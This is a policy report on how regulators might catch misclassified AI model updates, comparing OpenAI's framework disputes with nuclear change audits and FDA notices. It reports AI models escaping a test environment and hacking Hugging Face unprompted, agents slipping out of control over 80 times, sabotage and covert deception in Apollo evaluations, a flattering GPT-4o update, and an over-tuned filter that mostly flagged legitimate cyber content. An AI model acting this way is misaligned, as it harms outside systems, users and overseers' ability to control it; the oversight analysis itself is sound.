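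The High rating was itself a cautious decision. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but the model had passed the company's thresholds on three sets of tests and OpenAI could not rule it out. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises (hacking puzzles with a hidden answer), CVE-Bench, which uses known types of flaw in web applications, and the Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish. Irregular, an outside security company, ran tests of its own. The results were mixed:

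| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, scenarios solved | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: attacks on simulated networks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor did equally well on the capture-the-flag exercises and differed by only 3 percentage points on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance. The Cyber Range results are the best evidence of a real gain, because GPT-5.3-Codex solved several scenarios that its predecessor could not. But it solved none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest planning test. A less cautious developer could have used these results to argue for the lower tier.

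Caution burdened legitimate users. OpenAI added a filter for dangerous cyber content and tuned it to catch as much as possible. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24.1% of the model responses the filter flagged belonged in the restricted categories. Other developers have been cautious in ways that burden users less. For example, Anthropic ran a shorter set of tests on Claude Opus 4.1 that its policy did not require.

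The dispute was about whether the High rating also triggered the framework's safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said it did and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule. In a note in the system card, the company had called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

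Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said that the criterion did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That objection is hard to answer, because a developer that interprets its rule in the same document that announces the release can choose the reading that allows the release, whether or not that was the original meaning.

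OpenAI's reading also made the need for the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which the company acknowledged it had no robust tests for. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy on these tests and that internal experts agreed. But OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards unless it could rule out long-range autonomy.

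Some evidence in the system card pointed towards autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model still made progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI doesn't report how much human guidance the model had, so this is suggestive at most. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model scored an average of 0.88 out of 1 at sabotaging AI research when told to, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also found some covert deception, at low rates similar to those of earlier models. Apollo's results don't measure autonomy, but they bear on how much the missing safeguards mattered.

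OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, so it could not stop harm as it happened. The company conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the Midas Project's reading was right, OpenAI had probably not met its own rule.

The dispute was not clearly resolved. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and promised clearer wording in future versions of its framework. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

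### Which tier a version belongs to

The July 2026 dispute began when two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The unreleased model was not an update to a deployed product, but its tier still mattered because OpenAI had promised that if a model reached "Critical", the highest tier in its Preparedness Framework, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards.

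OpenAI had previously said that it was treating GPT-5.6 as High, the tier below Critical. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that critics argued from the models' behaviour that at least one of them now belonged in the Critical tier. A model can reach this tier, like Tier 3 in the company's Frontier Governance Framework, in either of two ways: by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems (for Critical, flaws "of all severity levels"), or by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

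Calvin said that the internal model seemed to meet the criteria and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework put the models in the Critical tier, since they had worked through a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he thought the framework might require more severe flaws than the ones the models had used, such as flaws that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

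Johnston's doubt applies only to the first route. A single attack could satisfy the second, however severe the flaws were, if Hugging Face counts as well-defended and the attack as new. The critics' case is therefore stronger by the second route, though it still depends on terms that the framework leaves open. The definition also describes a model pursuing a goal it was given, so it fits awkwardly here because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

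OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the tier, but a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if the incident did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. An outsider could not determine the right tier from the published definition and the facts then available.

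The incident also revived the February dispute. Johnston pointed out that OpenAI had exempted GPT-5.3-Codex from the misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy, whereas the July models had reportedly worked on their own for days. This suggests that the July models met OpenAI's own condition for the safeguards, though it does not prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

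### What regulators have done since

Several states responded to the incident. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reported that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. California opened a formal investigation and issued a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents.

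California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, which made the company a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR, though those incidents are not in themselves disputes about classification.

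No court has tested these allegations yet. Even if California wins, the classification disputes might remain unresolved, because a judge could find that OpenAI ran dangerous tests without proper monitoring and still not decide whether a model was Critical or what the framework required in February.

California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. NPR notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI has not answered the state's "detailed questions" about the incidents, so the full number may be higher.

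## Can a regulator catch misclassified updates by auditing change logs?

American nuclear plants have classified many of their own changes since 1962. When an operator wants to fit a new pump, rewrite a procedure or run an unusual test, it decides whether it needs approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If it decides that it doesn't, it records its reasons and goes ahead, and NRC inspectors later check a sample of the records. An AI regulator that audited developers' change logs would do much the same job, so the NRC's experience is a useful guide to what such audits can find.

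### How a nuclear operator classifies a change

The rule is 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, as of July 2026). Under it, the operator compares each change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows that it can cope with a set of possible accidents. The NRC relied on that report when it licensed the plant. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the full assessment of the reference version.

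The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, tests and experiments"* (2016) describes the steps an operator's staff follow when reviewing a change. In the applicability review, they check whether another regulation governs the change and whether it would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. Altering these limits always requires a licence amendment. Staff then screen the change by asking whether it would adversely affect the job a piece of equipment does in the safety analysis. If it would not, the change "screens out" and needs no further evaluation. Staff document the reason, with more detail for changes that matter more to safety.

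If a change does not screen out, staff write an evaluation. The operator must obtain a licence amendment first if the change would do any of the following:

1. increase the frequency of an accident in the safety report by more than a minimal amount;
2. increase the likelihood of a malfunction of safety equipment by more than a minimal amount;
3. increase the consequences of such an accident by more than a minimal amount;
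4. increase the consequences of such a malfunction by more than a minimal amount;
5. make a new type of accident possible;
6. make possible a malfunction with a new result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the safety analysis used.

The eighth criterion covers an operator that changes its calculation method without changing the plant. An AI developer could likewise make an update look harmless by switching to an easier benchmark. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a chapter of its inspection manual, accepts a changed method under this criterion if the results are "essentially the same", meaning within the margin of error for that type of analysis, even if they are less cautious. The European Code's benchmark test for "similarly safe or safer" models makes a similar allowance.

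The operator keeps records of changes to the plant until its licence ends, and records of procedures and tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a report briefly describing the changes and summarising each evaluation.

The audit gives an example of the process working as intended. An operator planned to install a flood outlet device that would affect equipment used to shut the reactor down safely. The operator's staff screened the modification and concluded that it did not need a full evaluation. NRC inspectors later reviewed the screening record and agreed.

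NRC staff estimated in 2015 that operators carried out about 475 screenings a year for each reactor, which led to about 5 full evaluations. The national total was about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. Operators applied for about one licence amendment per site every ten years on the criteria of 10 CFR 50.59 alone. At a site with a single reactor, that is one amendment for about every 4,750 screenings.

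Such a low rate could mean that operators design their changes to stay within the criteria, but it could also result from widespread under-classification. The NRC can tell which only by looking at individual decisions, and most of those never appear in the summary reports, which cover the evaluations. If an operator wrongly screened out a change, an inspector would have to find it in the plant's own files, among about 470 others from that year. An AI change log that listed only the updates a developer had examined closely would also omit any that were wrongly screened out.

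### Millstone and San Onofre

The rule's current wording came out of a scandal at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In 1995 the NRC recognised that Millstone Unit 1 had carried out refuelling outages in a way its safety report did not allow for, according to the NRC's *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (1997). The agency began reviewing the whole process and found that its staff and the operators had been interpreting the rule differently.

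At the time, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". NRC staff took this literally and required approval even when it was only uncertain whether the probability had risen. The industry's guidance, on which many operators had based their programmes, was looser. In some cases it let operators exceed the radiological consequences given in the safety report, which NRC staff thought broke the rule. An inspector and an operator could therefore agree on every fact in a record and still disagree about whether it showed a violation, much as OpenAI and the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

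The review also found that safety reports were out of date. Operators had not always made the required periodic revisions, and the NRC had not forced them to. This weakened the rule, because it applies to the plant "as described" in the report. If an operator had modified a system without adding the modification to the report, later changes to that part of the plant could go unevaluated. A system card that omitted one of a model's tools would create the same problem for an AI auditor. NRC inspectors now have a partial remedy. Under their manual, a change to a component missing from the report still needs evaluation if it could adversely affect a function that the report describes.

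NRC staff also wanted the rule to cover some cases of inaction. If an operator found a fault and did not repair it at the first reasonable opportunity, the staff regarded the delay as a "de facto change" to the plant, which required a prompt evaluation. An AI developer that discovers a flaw in a safeguard and leaves it unfixed for months has arguably also changed the system, because the safety assessment assumed that the safeguard worked.

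The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice announcing the rewritten rule, replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase", the wording of the current criteria. It also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", which operators had used for any change that needed approval. The NRC thought the term led people to confuse whether a change was safe with whether the agency had to review it. The distinction matters for AI too, because a developer can believe an update is safe and still be wrong to skip the reassessment.

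Under the new wording, operators no longer had to seek approval for trivial increases in risk, but they and the inspectors had to decide what "minimal" meant. Much can depend on such judgements, as events at the San Onofre plant in California later showed. Its operator applied 10 CFR 50.59 when it replaced the steam generators (large heat exchangers that use the reactor's heat to turn water into steam) in Units 2 and 3. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and neither reactor produced power again.

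The Inspector General's office examined how the NRC had overseen the operator's use of the rule and reported in October 2014. The NRC then published its own review, promising more training and better internal procedures. In April 2016 it sent out a notice that went over the problems with the replacement and restated its position on the rule, and it introduced an online training module for inspectors. These remedies were mostly about judgement. The difficulty was deciding whether the operator had classified the steam generator replacement correctly. Checking more records would not have helped, because no inspector could overlook such a large project.

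### Inspectors, training and unread reports

The 2016 audit found that inspectors struggled with the rule. NRC staff told the auditors that the main guidance, written by the industry's trade association and endorsed by the NRC, was hard to use because it had convoluted language, gave too few examples of violations, and did not clearly define a "more than minimal" increase. An inspector with over ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to work out what the phrase meant. The NRC branch responsible for the rule nevertheless considered the guidance the best in existence and knew of only one request for clarification, which concerned digital controls.

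Inspectors received little training on the rule. Those with more than ten years' experience said they had received no formal training on it since they first qualified. One regional office had organised its own seminar, but the person who developed it said the region could not afford another. The online module took an hour or two, and staff disagreed about whether it would be repeated each year. A draft internal study had reportedly concluded that inspectors lacked effective training, but nobody had sent it to the branch responsible for the rule.

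The NRC also decided to stop reviewing operators' summary reports from October 2016, although operators still had to submit them. Some headquarters staff believed that the regional offices would take over the reviews, but those offices had heard nothing official. Managers then said that the agency would no longer review the reports because inspections provided enough oversight. The reports had never covered most screenings, so the loss may have been small. But a regulator could likewise stop reviewing AI developers' change logs while the law still required developers to file them.

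Since then, the NRC has cut back the inspections as well. In July 2025 it told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples under each procedure instead of the usual, higher number. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) estimated that this and other changes would reduce direct inspection hours by 38%. It proposed abolishing the separate procedure for inspecting plant modifications and dividing its contents among other inspections. It also proposed reducing engineering inspections from an average of 280 hours a year per site to 175. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued in March, the commissioners approved the plan but made the 175-hour inspection happen every three years instead of every year. That lowers the average to about 58 hours a year, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering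 Inspection Procedure Changes*, a presentation by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy. This is 79% below the original 280 hours. Engineering inspections cover much more than 10 CFR 50.59, so inspectors won't necessarily read 79% fewer change records, but they will have less time for them.

The agency has evidence that plants have become safer. Events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years, and emergency shutdowns roughly halved. But these figures measure the condition of the plants, not the accuracy of operators' classifications. The NRC also considered how many findings each type of inspection produced per hour, which is a risky basis for cuts because inspectors find fewer problems when they inspect less. Low-significance findings were lowest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. According to one of the NRC's vote documents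 on the plan, engineering inspections provide "a critical check on latent design and program vulnerabilities".

The commissioners did order structured refresher training for all regional inspectors, almost ten years after the Inspector General recommended recurring training on 10 CFR 50.59. They also allowed for more inspection if safety declined significantly. But the NRC may have trouble keeping the necessary expertise. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

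The NRC may soon loosen the rule. Under a July 2026 proposal, operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase was no more than minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). This might make the phrase that inspectors found so hard to apply easier to check, because they could recalculate the estimate if they understood the operator's risk model. The proposal would also let operators change some evaluation methods without NRC review if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking them. That would weaken the eighth criterion and give operators more control over the evaluation methods as well as the evaluations. The NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

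### What a sample can find

Even an expert inspector can judge only the records in the sample. Suppose a log has *N* entries, of which *k* are misclassified, and an inspector examines *n* of them at random. The chance that the sample misses every misclassified entry is a product of *k* fractions:

P(miss) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

The 2016 audit does not estimate how often operators misclassify changes, so assume that 5 of a reactor's 475 screenings in a year are wrong. With a random sample of 25, the chance of missing all five is

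450/475 × 449/474 × 448/473 × 447/472 × 446/471 ≈ 0.76

The inspector therefore has about a 24% chance of seeing at least one of them. A sample of 100 raises the chance to about 70%, and reaching 90% would take about 175 entries, more than a third of the log. An AI developer's log might be much shorter. If it had 40 updates and 2 were misclassified, a sample of 10 would have about a 44% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 27 would have a 90% chance.

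An audit that finds no errors is weak evidence that the log has none. If 50 of the 475 entries were wrong, a random sample of 25 would still miss them all about 6% of the time. If only 5 were wrong, it would miss them all 76% of the time. Repeating the audit annually helps gradually. If a developer made 5 such errors every year, three annual samples of 25 would have about a 56% chance of catching at least one, but by then some of the errors would be up to three years old. Random audits are therefore much better at exposing a developer that habitually under-classifies its updates than at catching the single most important misclassification.

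An inspector can do better by concentrating on the entries most likely to matter. Suppose that 50 of the 475 entries look risky, perhaps because they affect emergency cooling, and that 4 of the 5 misclassified entries are among them. The inspector examines 20 of the risky-looking entries and 5 of the other 425. For the AI log, suppose that 10 of the 40 updates look risky, that both misclassified updates are among them, and that the inspector examines 8 of those 10 and 2 of the other 30. The chance of seeing at least one misclassified entry then rises steeply, although the samples are no larger. It collapses if all the misclassified entries are among those that looked safe:

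| Log and sample | Random sample | Weighted sample, errors mostly or all among risky-looking entries | Weighted sample, errors all among safe-looking entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 475 entries, 5 misclassified | 24% | 88% | 6% |
| 10 of 40 entries, 2 misclassified | 44% | 98% | 13% |

If the inspector used the developer's own risk ratings to choose which entries to check, the inspector would tend to miss the updates that the developer had wrongly rated as low risk. It would be safer to select entries by facts that are harder to misrepresent, such as the computing power used for training, access to a new tool, a relaxed safeguard or a jump in a benchmark score. Part of the sample should remain random, because an update can be dangerous for reasons nobody anticipated. For example, selection criteria designed around bioweapons and cyberattacks might well have missed the April 2025 update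 that made GPT-4o flatter users.

All these percentages hold only if the inspector recognises every misclassified entry they see. If an inspector recognised only half of them, the 44% chance of catching an error in the AI log would fall to about 24%. At that recognition rate, better training can improve detection as much as a larger sample.

### What an AI change log would have to contain

An inspector can check a classification only if the log preserves the evidence behind it. The nuclear rule requires a written explanation of why a change needed no amendment, and an AI log would need at least the following for each update:

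- the exact configuration before and after the update, including the weights, system prompt, tools, inference compute and safeguards, with stored copies that the developer can run again;
- the reference version, and how far the model has moved from it in total, as well as since the previous release;
- the parts of the existing safety justification that the update could affect;
- the tests, with their results, margins of error and any change in method since the last full assessment;
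- the reasons for the classification, written before release;
- any objections from staff or testers, and the name of the person who made the final decision.

For the GPT-4o update, such an entry would have shown that testers had doubts and that there was no test for flattery. An inspector might have questioned the classification on that evidence alone, before users complained. That is easier to say in hindsight, and an inspector who read the entry a month later would have learned nothing the public didn't already know. Such entries would be more useful for faults that users can't see.

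A developer should answer the same questions every time it justifies a classification, as in nuclear evaluations. Otherwise, it can discuss only the points that favour classifying the update as minor. Some of the nuclear criteria apply well to AI. A developer can ask whether an update makes a new type of harm possible, weakens a safeguard that the last assessment relied on, or comes with a change in testing method. The first four criteria are harder to apply because they require a list of analysed accidents, each with a frequency and consequences, and no AI developer has anything comparable for its models. A workable substitute would be to list the dangerous tasks the model failed in its last full assessment and check whether the updated model still fails them.

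The log also needs a rule for what counts as one change. When the NRC rewrote 10 CFR 50.59, several commenters wanted to evaluate changes together if one made the others necessary, if they addressed the same problem, or if they belonged to a single project. There is a good case for combining changes when one depends on another. The single-project test is much looser, since a developer could call almost anything a project and use a stronger filter to offset a more dangerous capability in the same entry. But splitting changes can hide their combined effect, as separate entries for each part of the GPT-4o update would have done.

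A reasonable rule would require one entry for everything released to users together, listing each component separately and comparing the whole with the reference version. Trials with a small share of users should have entries too, because a faulty model can do harm during a trial. The nuclear rule also covers tests and experiments as well as permanent changes. Minor edits to a system prompt could have one-line entries, which would keep the work manageable and still let an inspector pick one and ask for more detail. An inspector would need other means to discover updates that the developer leaves out of the log.

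### What the inspector needs

An inspector who could read only the log could check whether the stated reasons made sense, but not whether they were true. To check the evidence, the inspector would need to run the old and new versions side by side, including versions without the usual refusals, and question the people who tested them. The inspector would also need the original test outputs, because a summary score can hide the fact that a model refused the tasks or ran out of time. The NRC has an advantage here because it stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating power reactor. They see the plant every day and don't depend entirely on the operator's records.

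The inspection manual also tells NRC inspectors to understand why the agency licensed the plant, because otherwise they can't review a change independently. They can consult the NRC's own safety evaluation of the plant. An AI inspector would often have no equivalent, since a developer may have judged the reference version acceptable without any regulator's approval. The inspector would be comparing the update with a safety argument that no outsider had tested, so even a careful audit might confirm only that the update was consistent with a flawed one.

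The amount of work looks manageable. Suppose a specialist needs five days to check one entry properly. Checking ten entries a year from each of the 5 to 15 companies that the European Code's drafters had in mind would take 250 to 750 working days, or roughly one to four full-time specialists. Checking all 40 entries in each log would take about 5 to 14 specialists. The NRC could never examine 49,000 decisions a year this closely, but an AI regulator with so few companies to oversee might be able to check every substantial update and sample only the trivial ones. These figures leave out computing costs and assume that the regulator can hire people with the right skills, which may be the hardest part. Private auditors could add capacity, though developers might be paying them.

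Whoever audits the logs will need better instructions than the NRC's inspectors had. A phrase like "substantially modified" will cause as much trouble as "more than minimal" unless the regulator publishes examples of updates that do and don't qualify, and explains why. Inspectors also need to agree with one another. NRC regions once differed widely in how many low-level findings they recorded, with the gap peaking in 2013. From 2015 the agency gave inspectors guidance and training on what counted as more than a minor issue, and the regions became more consistent. But the training was not repeated, and NRC staff acknowledged in 2026 that its effect was fading as inspectors left. An AI regulator could check for the same drift by having two inspectors independently classify some of the same updates, without seeing the developer's classification.

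## Is notice before release better than a report afterwards?

An audit of change logs finds a misclassified update only after the developer has released it, whereas advance notice lets the regulator object before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long used both approaches, learning of some changes to medical products before they reach patients and of others in annual reports. A 2005 case involving an implanted heart device shows how little a report can achieve after the event.

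### Four routes for a change to a drug

Under the drug rule, 21 CFR 314.70 (eCFR, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*), the manufacturer of an approved drug must notify the FDA of every change to the conditions of the approval, such as the formula, production process or label, unless the approval already allows the variation. The manufacturer assesses the effects of the change and chooses one of four ways to notify the agency. For changes to the product or its production, the choice depends on the change's potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, insofar as these affect safety or effectiveness.

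| Type of change | When the manufacturer may ship | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Major: substantial potential for harm | After the FDA approves the change | A new formula; a different sterilisation method |
| Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives notice, unless it objects | A different production scale, with different equipment, in the finishing steps of a protein drug |
| In a category that the FDA has designated | As soon as the FDA receives notice | An extra quality test; a stronger warning on the label |
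| Minor: minimal potential for harm | At once, with a description in the next annual report | Replacement equipment of the same design; a code stamped on an ordinary tablet |

The 1985 version of the rule had only three routes: prior approval, notice at the time of the change and an annual report. The FDA reasoned that it should review the riskiest changes before the product reached anyone, but that firms could make less risky changes at the same time as they notified the agency. The FDA (2004) later implemented a 1997 law by adopting a version with the 30-day wait.

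The rule is stricter about relaxing a check than about adding one. A manufacturer can add a quality test as soon as the FDA receives notice. Relaxing a specification normally needs prior approval, although 30 days' notice is enough if the manufacturer is following an official compendium (a published set of drug standards). An AI regulator could treat safeguards the same way, letting developers release a stricter filter immediately but making them wait to release a looser one.

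The FDA receives a record of even minor changes, because the annual report must describe each one in full, with its date and the data from any tests. Nuclear operators' summary reports omit the changes that the operators screened out.

### How the FDA can correct a classification

A manufacturer that uses the 30-day route must explain the basis for the change and send the FDA the studies and data behind its assessment. If the FDA replies within 30 days that the change needs prior approval, the manufacturer must keep the altered drug off the market until it gets that approval. If required information is missing, the FDA can also halt distribution until the manufacturer supplies it.

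The 30-day notice period is the part of the rule most worth copying for AI. In that time the FDA only has to decide whether the manufacturer chose the right route, without completing a full review or proving that the change is dangerous. It can then correct a mistake before anyone takes the altered drug. An AI regulator could likewise read a developer's reasons for calling an update moderate and require a reassessment before release if those reasons were unconvincing.

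If the FDA says nothing for 30 days, the manufacturer may ship, but the FDA can still disapprove the change later and order the manufacturer to stop distributing the drug. A firm that ships on day 31 accepts that risk, so it needs to know how long the review will last. BIO, the biotechnology trade group, complained in its *Comments regarding Changes to an Approved NDA or Abbreviated NDA* of an inconsistency in what applicants learn about the review period.

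The rule does not require the FDA to publish how many 30-day notices it receives, how many it moves to prior approval or how much delay results. The argument for copying this route therefore rests on its design rather than on data on how often it catches errors. The design also has a gap, because if a manufacturer wrongly treats a serious change as minor, the FDA may not hear of it until the next annual report. Guidant, a maker of heart devices, exposed a similar gap in the separate rules for medical devices.

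### What Guidant told the FDA

Guidant made implantable defibrillators, which detect a dangerous heart rhythm and correct it with a shock. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota explains that a manufacturer of devices in this class needed the FDA's approval before making any modification that affected safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that told the FDA a change affected neither was in effect classifying it as one that needed no approval.

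Guidant knew from 2002 that one of its defibrillators, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, could short-circuit and fail to deliver a shock, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Charged in Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*. The company changed the design that November to correct the fault. In August 2003, it told the FDA that the change did not affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Prosecutors charged that this was false because the fault could kill a patient. In 2010, Guidant pleaded guilty to making the false statement.

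The false statement probably appeared in an annual report. In *F.D.A. Had Report of Short Circuit in Heart Devices*, Meier (2005) wrote that Guidant said it had disclosed the change in its 2003 annual report. The company's reporting year ended in May and it usually filed about three months later, which fits the August date. Guidant therefore told the FDA in the report that it had changed the design, but hid the reason. It also kept selling older versions of the device after developing the improved one.

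In February 2005 Guidant sent the FDA its annual report for the year to May 2004. A table on page 60 of a 96-page section listed 10 Prizm 2 DRs with an "electrical short", a more specific term than the "electrical overstress" used in earlier reports. Joshua Oukrop, a college student, died in March when his Prizm 2 DR short-circuited. Guidant told doctors about the flaw in May, after three years of silence. In June, Meier (2005) reported in *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices* that the company was recalling about 29,000 devices of three models at the FDA's urging. By then Guidant knew of 28 short circuits among the 26,000 Prizm 2 DRs it had made before the design change, or about one in 930.

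Several things help explain why nobody acted sooner. The 2003 report gave the FDA no reason to examine the design change closely. The short circuits appeared as one line in a long annual report filed on paper, and the FDA treated such reports as confidential, so doctors could not look up the figure. It is unclear when the FDA read the report. The agency's policy was to review annual reports within 90 days, but the head of its device centre, Daniel Schultz, was not familiar with this one and did not know what share the agency reviewed on time.

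Reading the report promptly might not have saved Oukrop either, because he died about a month after the FDA received it, and the FDA's 90 days would have run until May. Guidant's delay in filing mattered more. If Guidant had filed three months after the end of its reporting year, as usual, the 90 days would have expired in late November 2004, well before his death.

*Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006) concluded that Guidant's own criteria would not have led to a letter to doctors or a recall without the newspaper coverage. The panel, which Guidant had commissioned, also stated that the company had reported the defects to the FDA as required. The later guilty plea contradicts this, at least for the 2003 report.

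With advance notice, the FDA would have learned about the new design nine months earlier, while Guidant was still selling the old one. But the notice would have helped only if Guidant's explanation was honest or a reviewer had the evidence to doubt it. Another Guidant product, the Contak Renewal, had a similar fault. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*, Guidant falsely told the FDA that its proposed changes to the Renewal were meant to improve the process, not to correct dangerous flaws.

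An AI developer's notice should therefore describe what changed and include the incidents, complaints and test failures that prompted the update. A false notice should carry a serious penalty. Guidant was sentenced to pay more than $296 million and serve three years' probation for the false report on the Prizm 2 DR and for failing to report a correction to the Renewal, but the sentence came more than seven years after the false report.

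### The reports that AI developers already make

Most reports that AI developers owe to governments follow a schedule, regardless of when models are updated. California's SB 53 requires developers to report on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act will require the same, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to writing these reports. In Europe, an updated Model Report can reach the AI Office after the update has reached users.

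Reports on internal use could give a regulator early warning, because companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before they release it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, six weeks later. But a quarterly report can miss a period that short. If reporting dates fall at random, the chance that one falls within a given six weeks is 42/91, or about 46%. For a model used internally for only three weeks, the chance is about 23%.

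The US government has also sought access before release. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported on 29 July that the government was close to completing a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before their public release. At that point it was unclear how the reviews would work, what would count as a frontier model and whether the framework was truly voluntary.

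If the definition of a frontier model covered only new flagship models, a developer could give an existing model more tools or inference compute without any review. The government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners that summer shows that an informal arrangement can hold back a release. But under such an arrangement, a developer doesn't know in advance which updates to submit, and may refuse to comply if it expects no penalty.

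### Reports triggered by a change in risk

Delaney and colleagues propose a decision tree in which a change in risk can trigger a report, as can the passing of three months. It relies on the developer having a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The developer asks three questions about each internal system:

1. **Is the system in scope?** It is if it poses a higher risk than any system the developer has released to the public. It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards or be the product of a new training method that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. If the system is out of scope, the developer owes only its ordinary reports.
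2. **Has the previous safety case stopped holding?** The developer considers means, motive and opportunity: whether the model, or an employee misusing it, could cause serious harm, would be inclined to, and would have the chance to do so undetected. If the risk from any of these has risen, or a significant unforeseen incident has occurred, the developer sends the regulator an update within 14 days. The update covers the whole safety case if the change has significantly invalidated it, and only the affected parts otherwise. A developer with no safety case must write one.
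3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the developer sends a quarterly report, which may largely repeat the previous one if little has changed.

The quarterly report is a second check, for small changes that add up. These are a particular risk with internal models because developers keep trying short-lived variants. The report would work best if it compared the current system with the one in the last full safety case.

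The 14-day update is no substitute for a waiting period, because the developer can use the riskier system in the meantime, but it could still reach the regulator before the public release. For Mythos Preview, a report sent 14 days after 24 February would have arrived four weeks before the announcement. That is close to the 30 days the FDA has for a moderate drug change, although the regulator would also need the power to delay the release.

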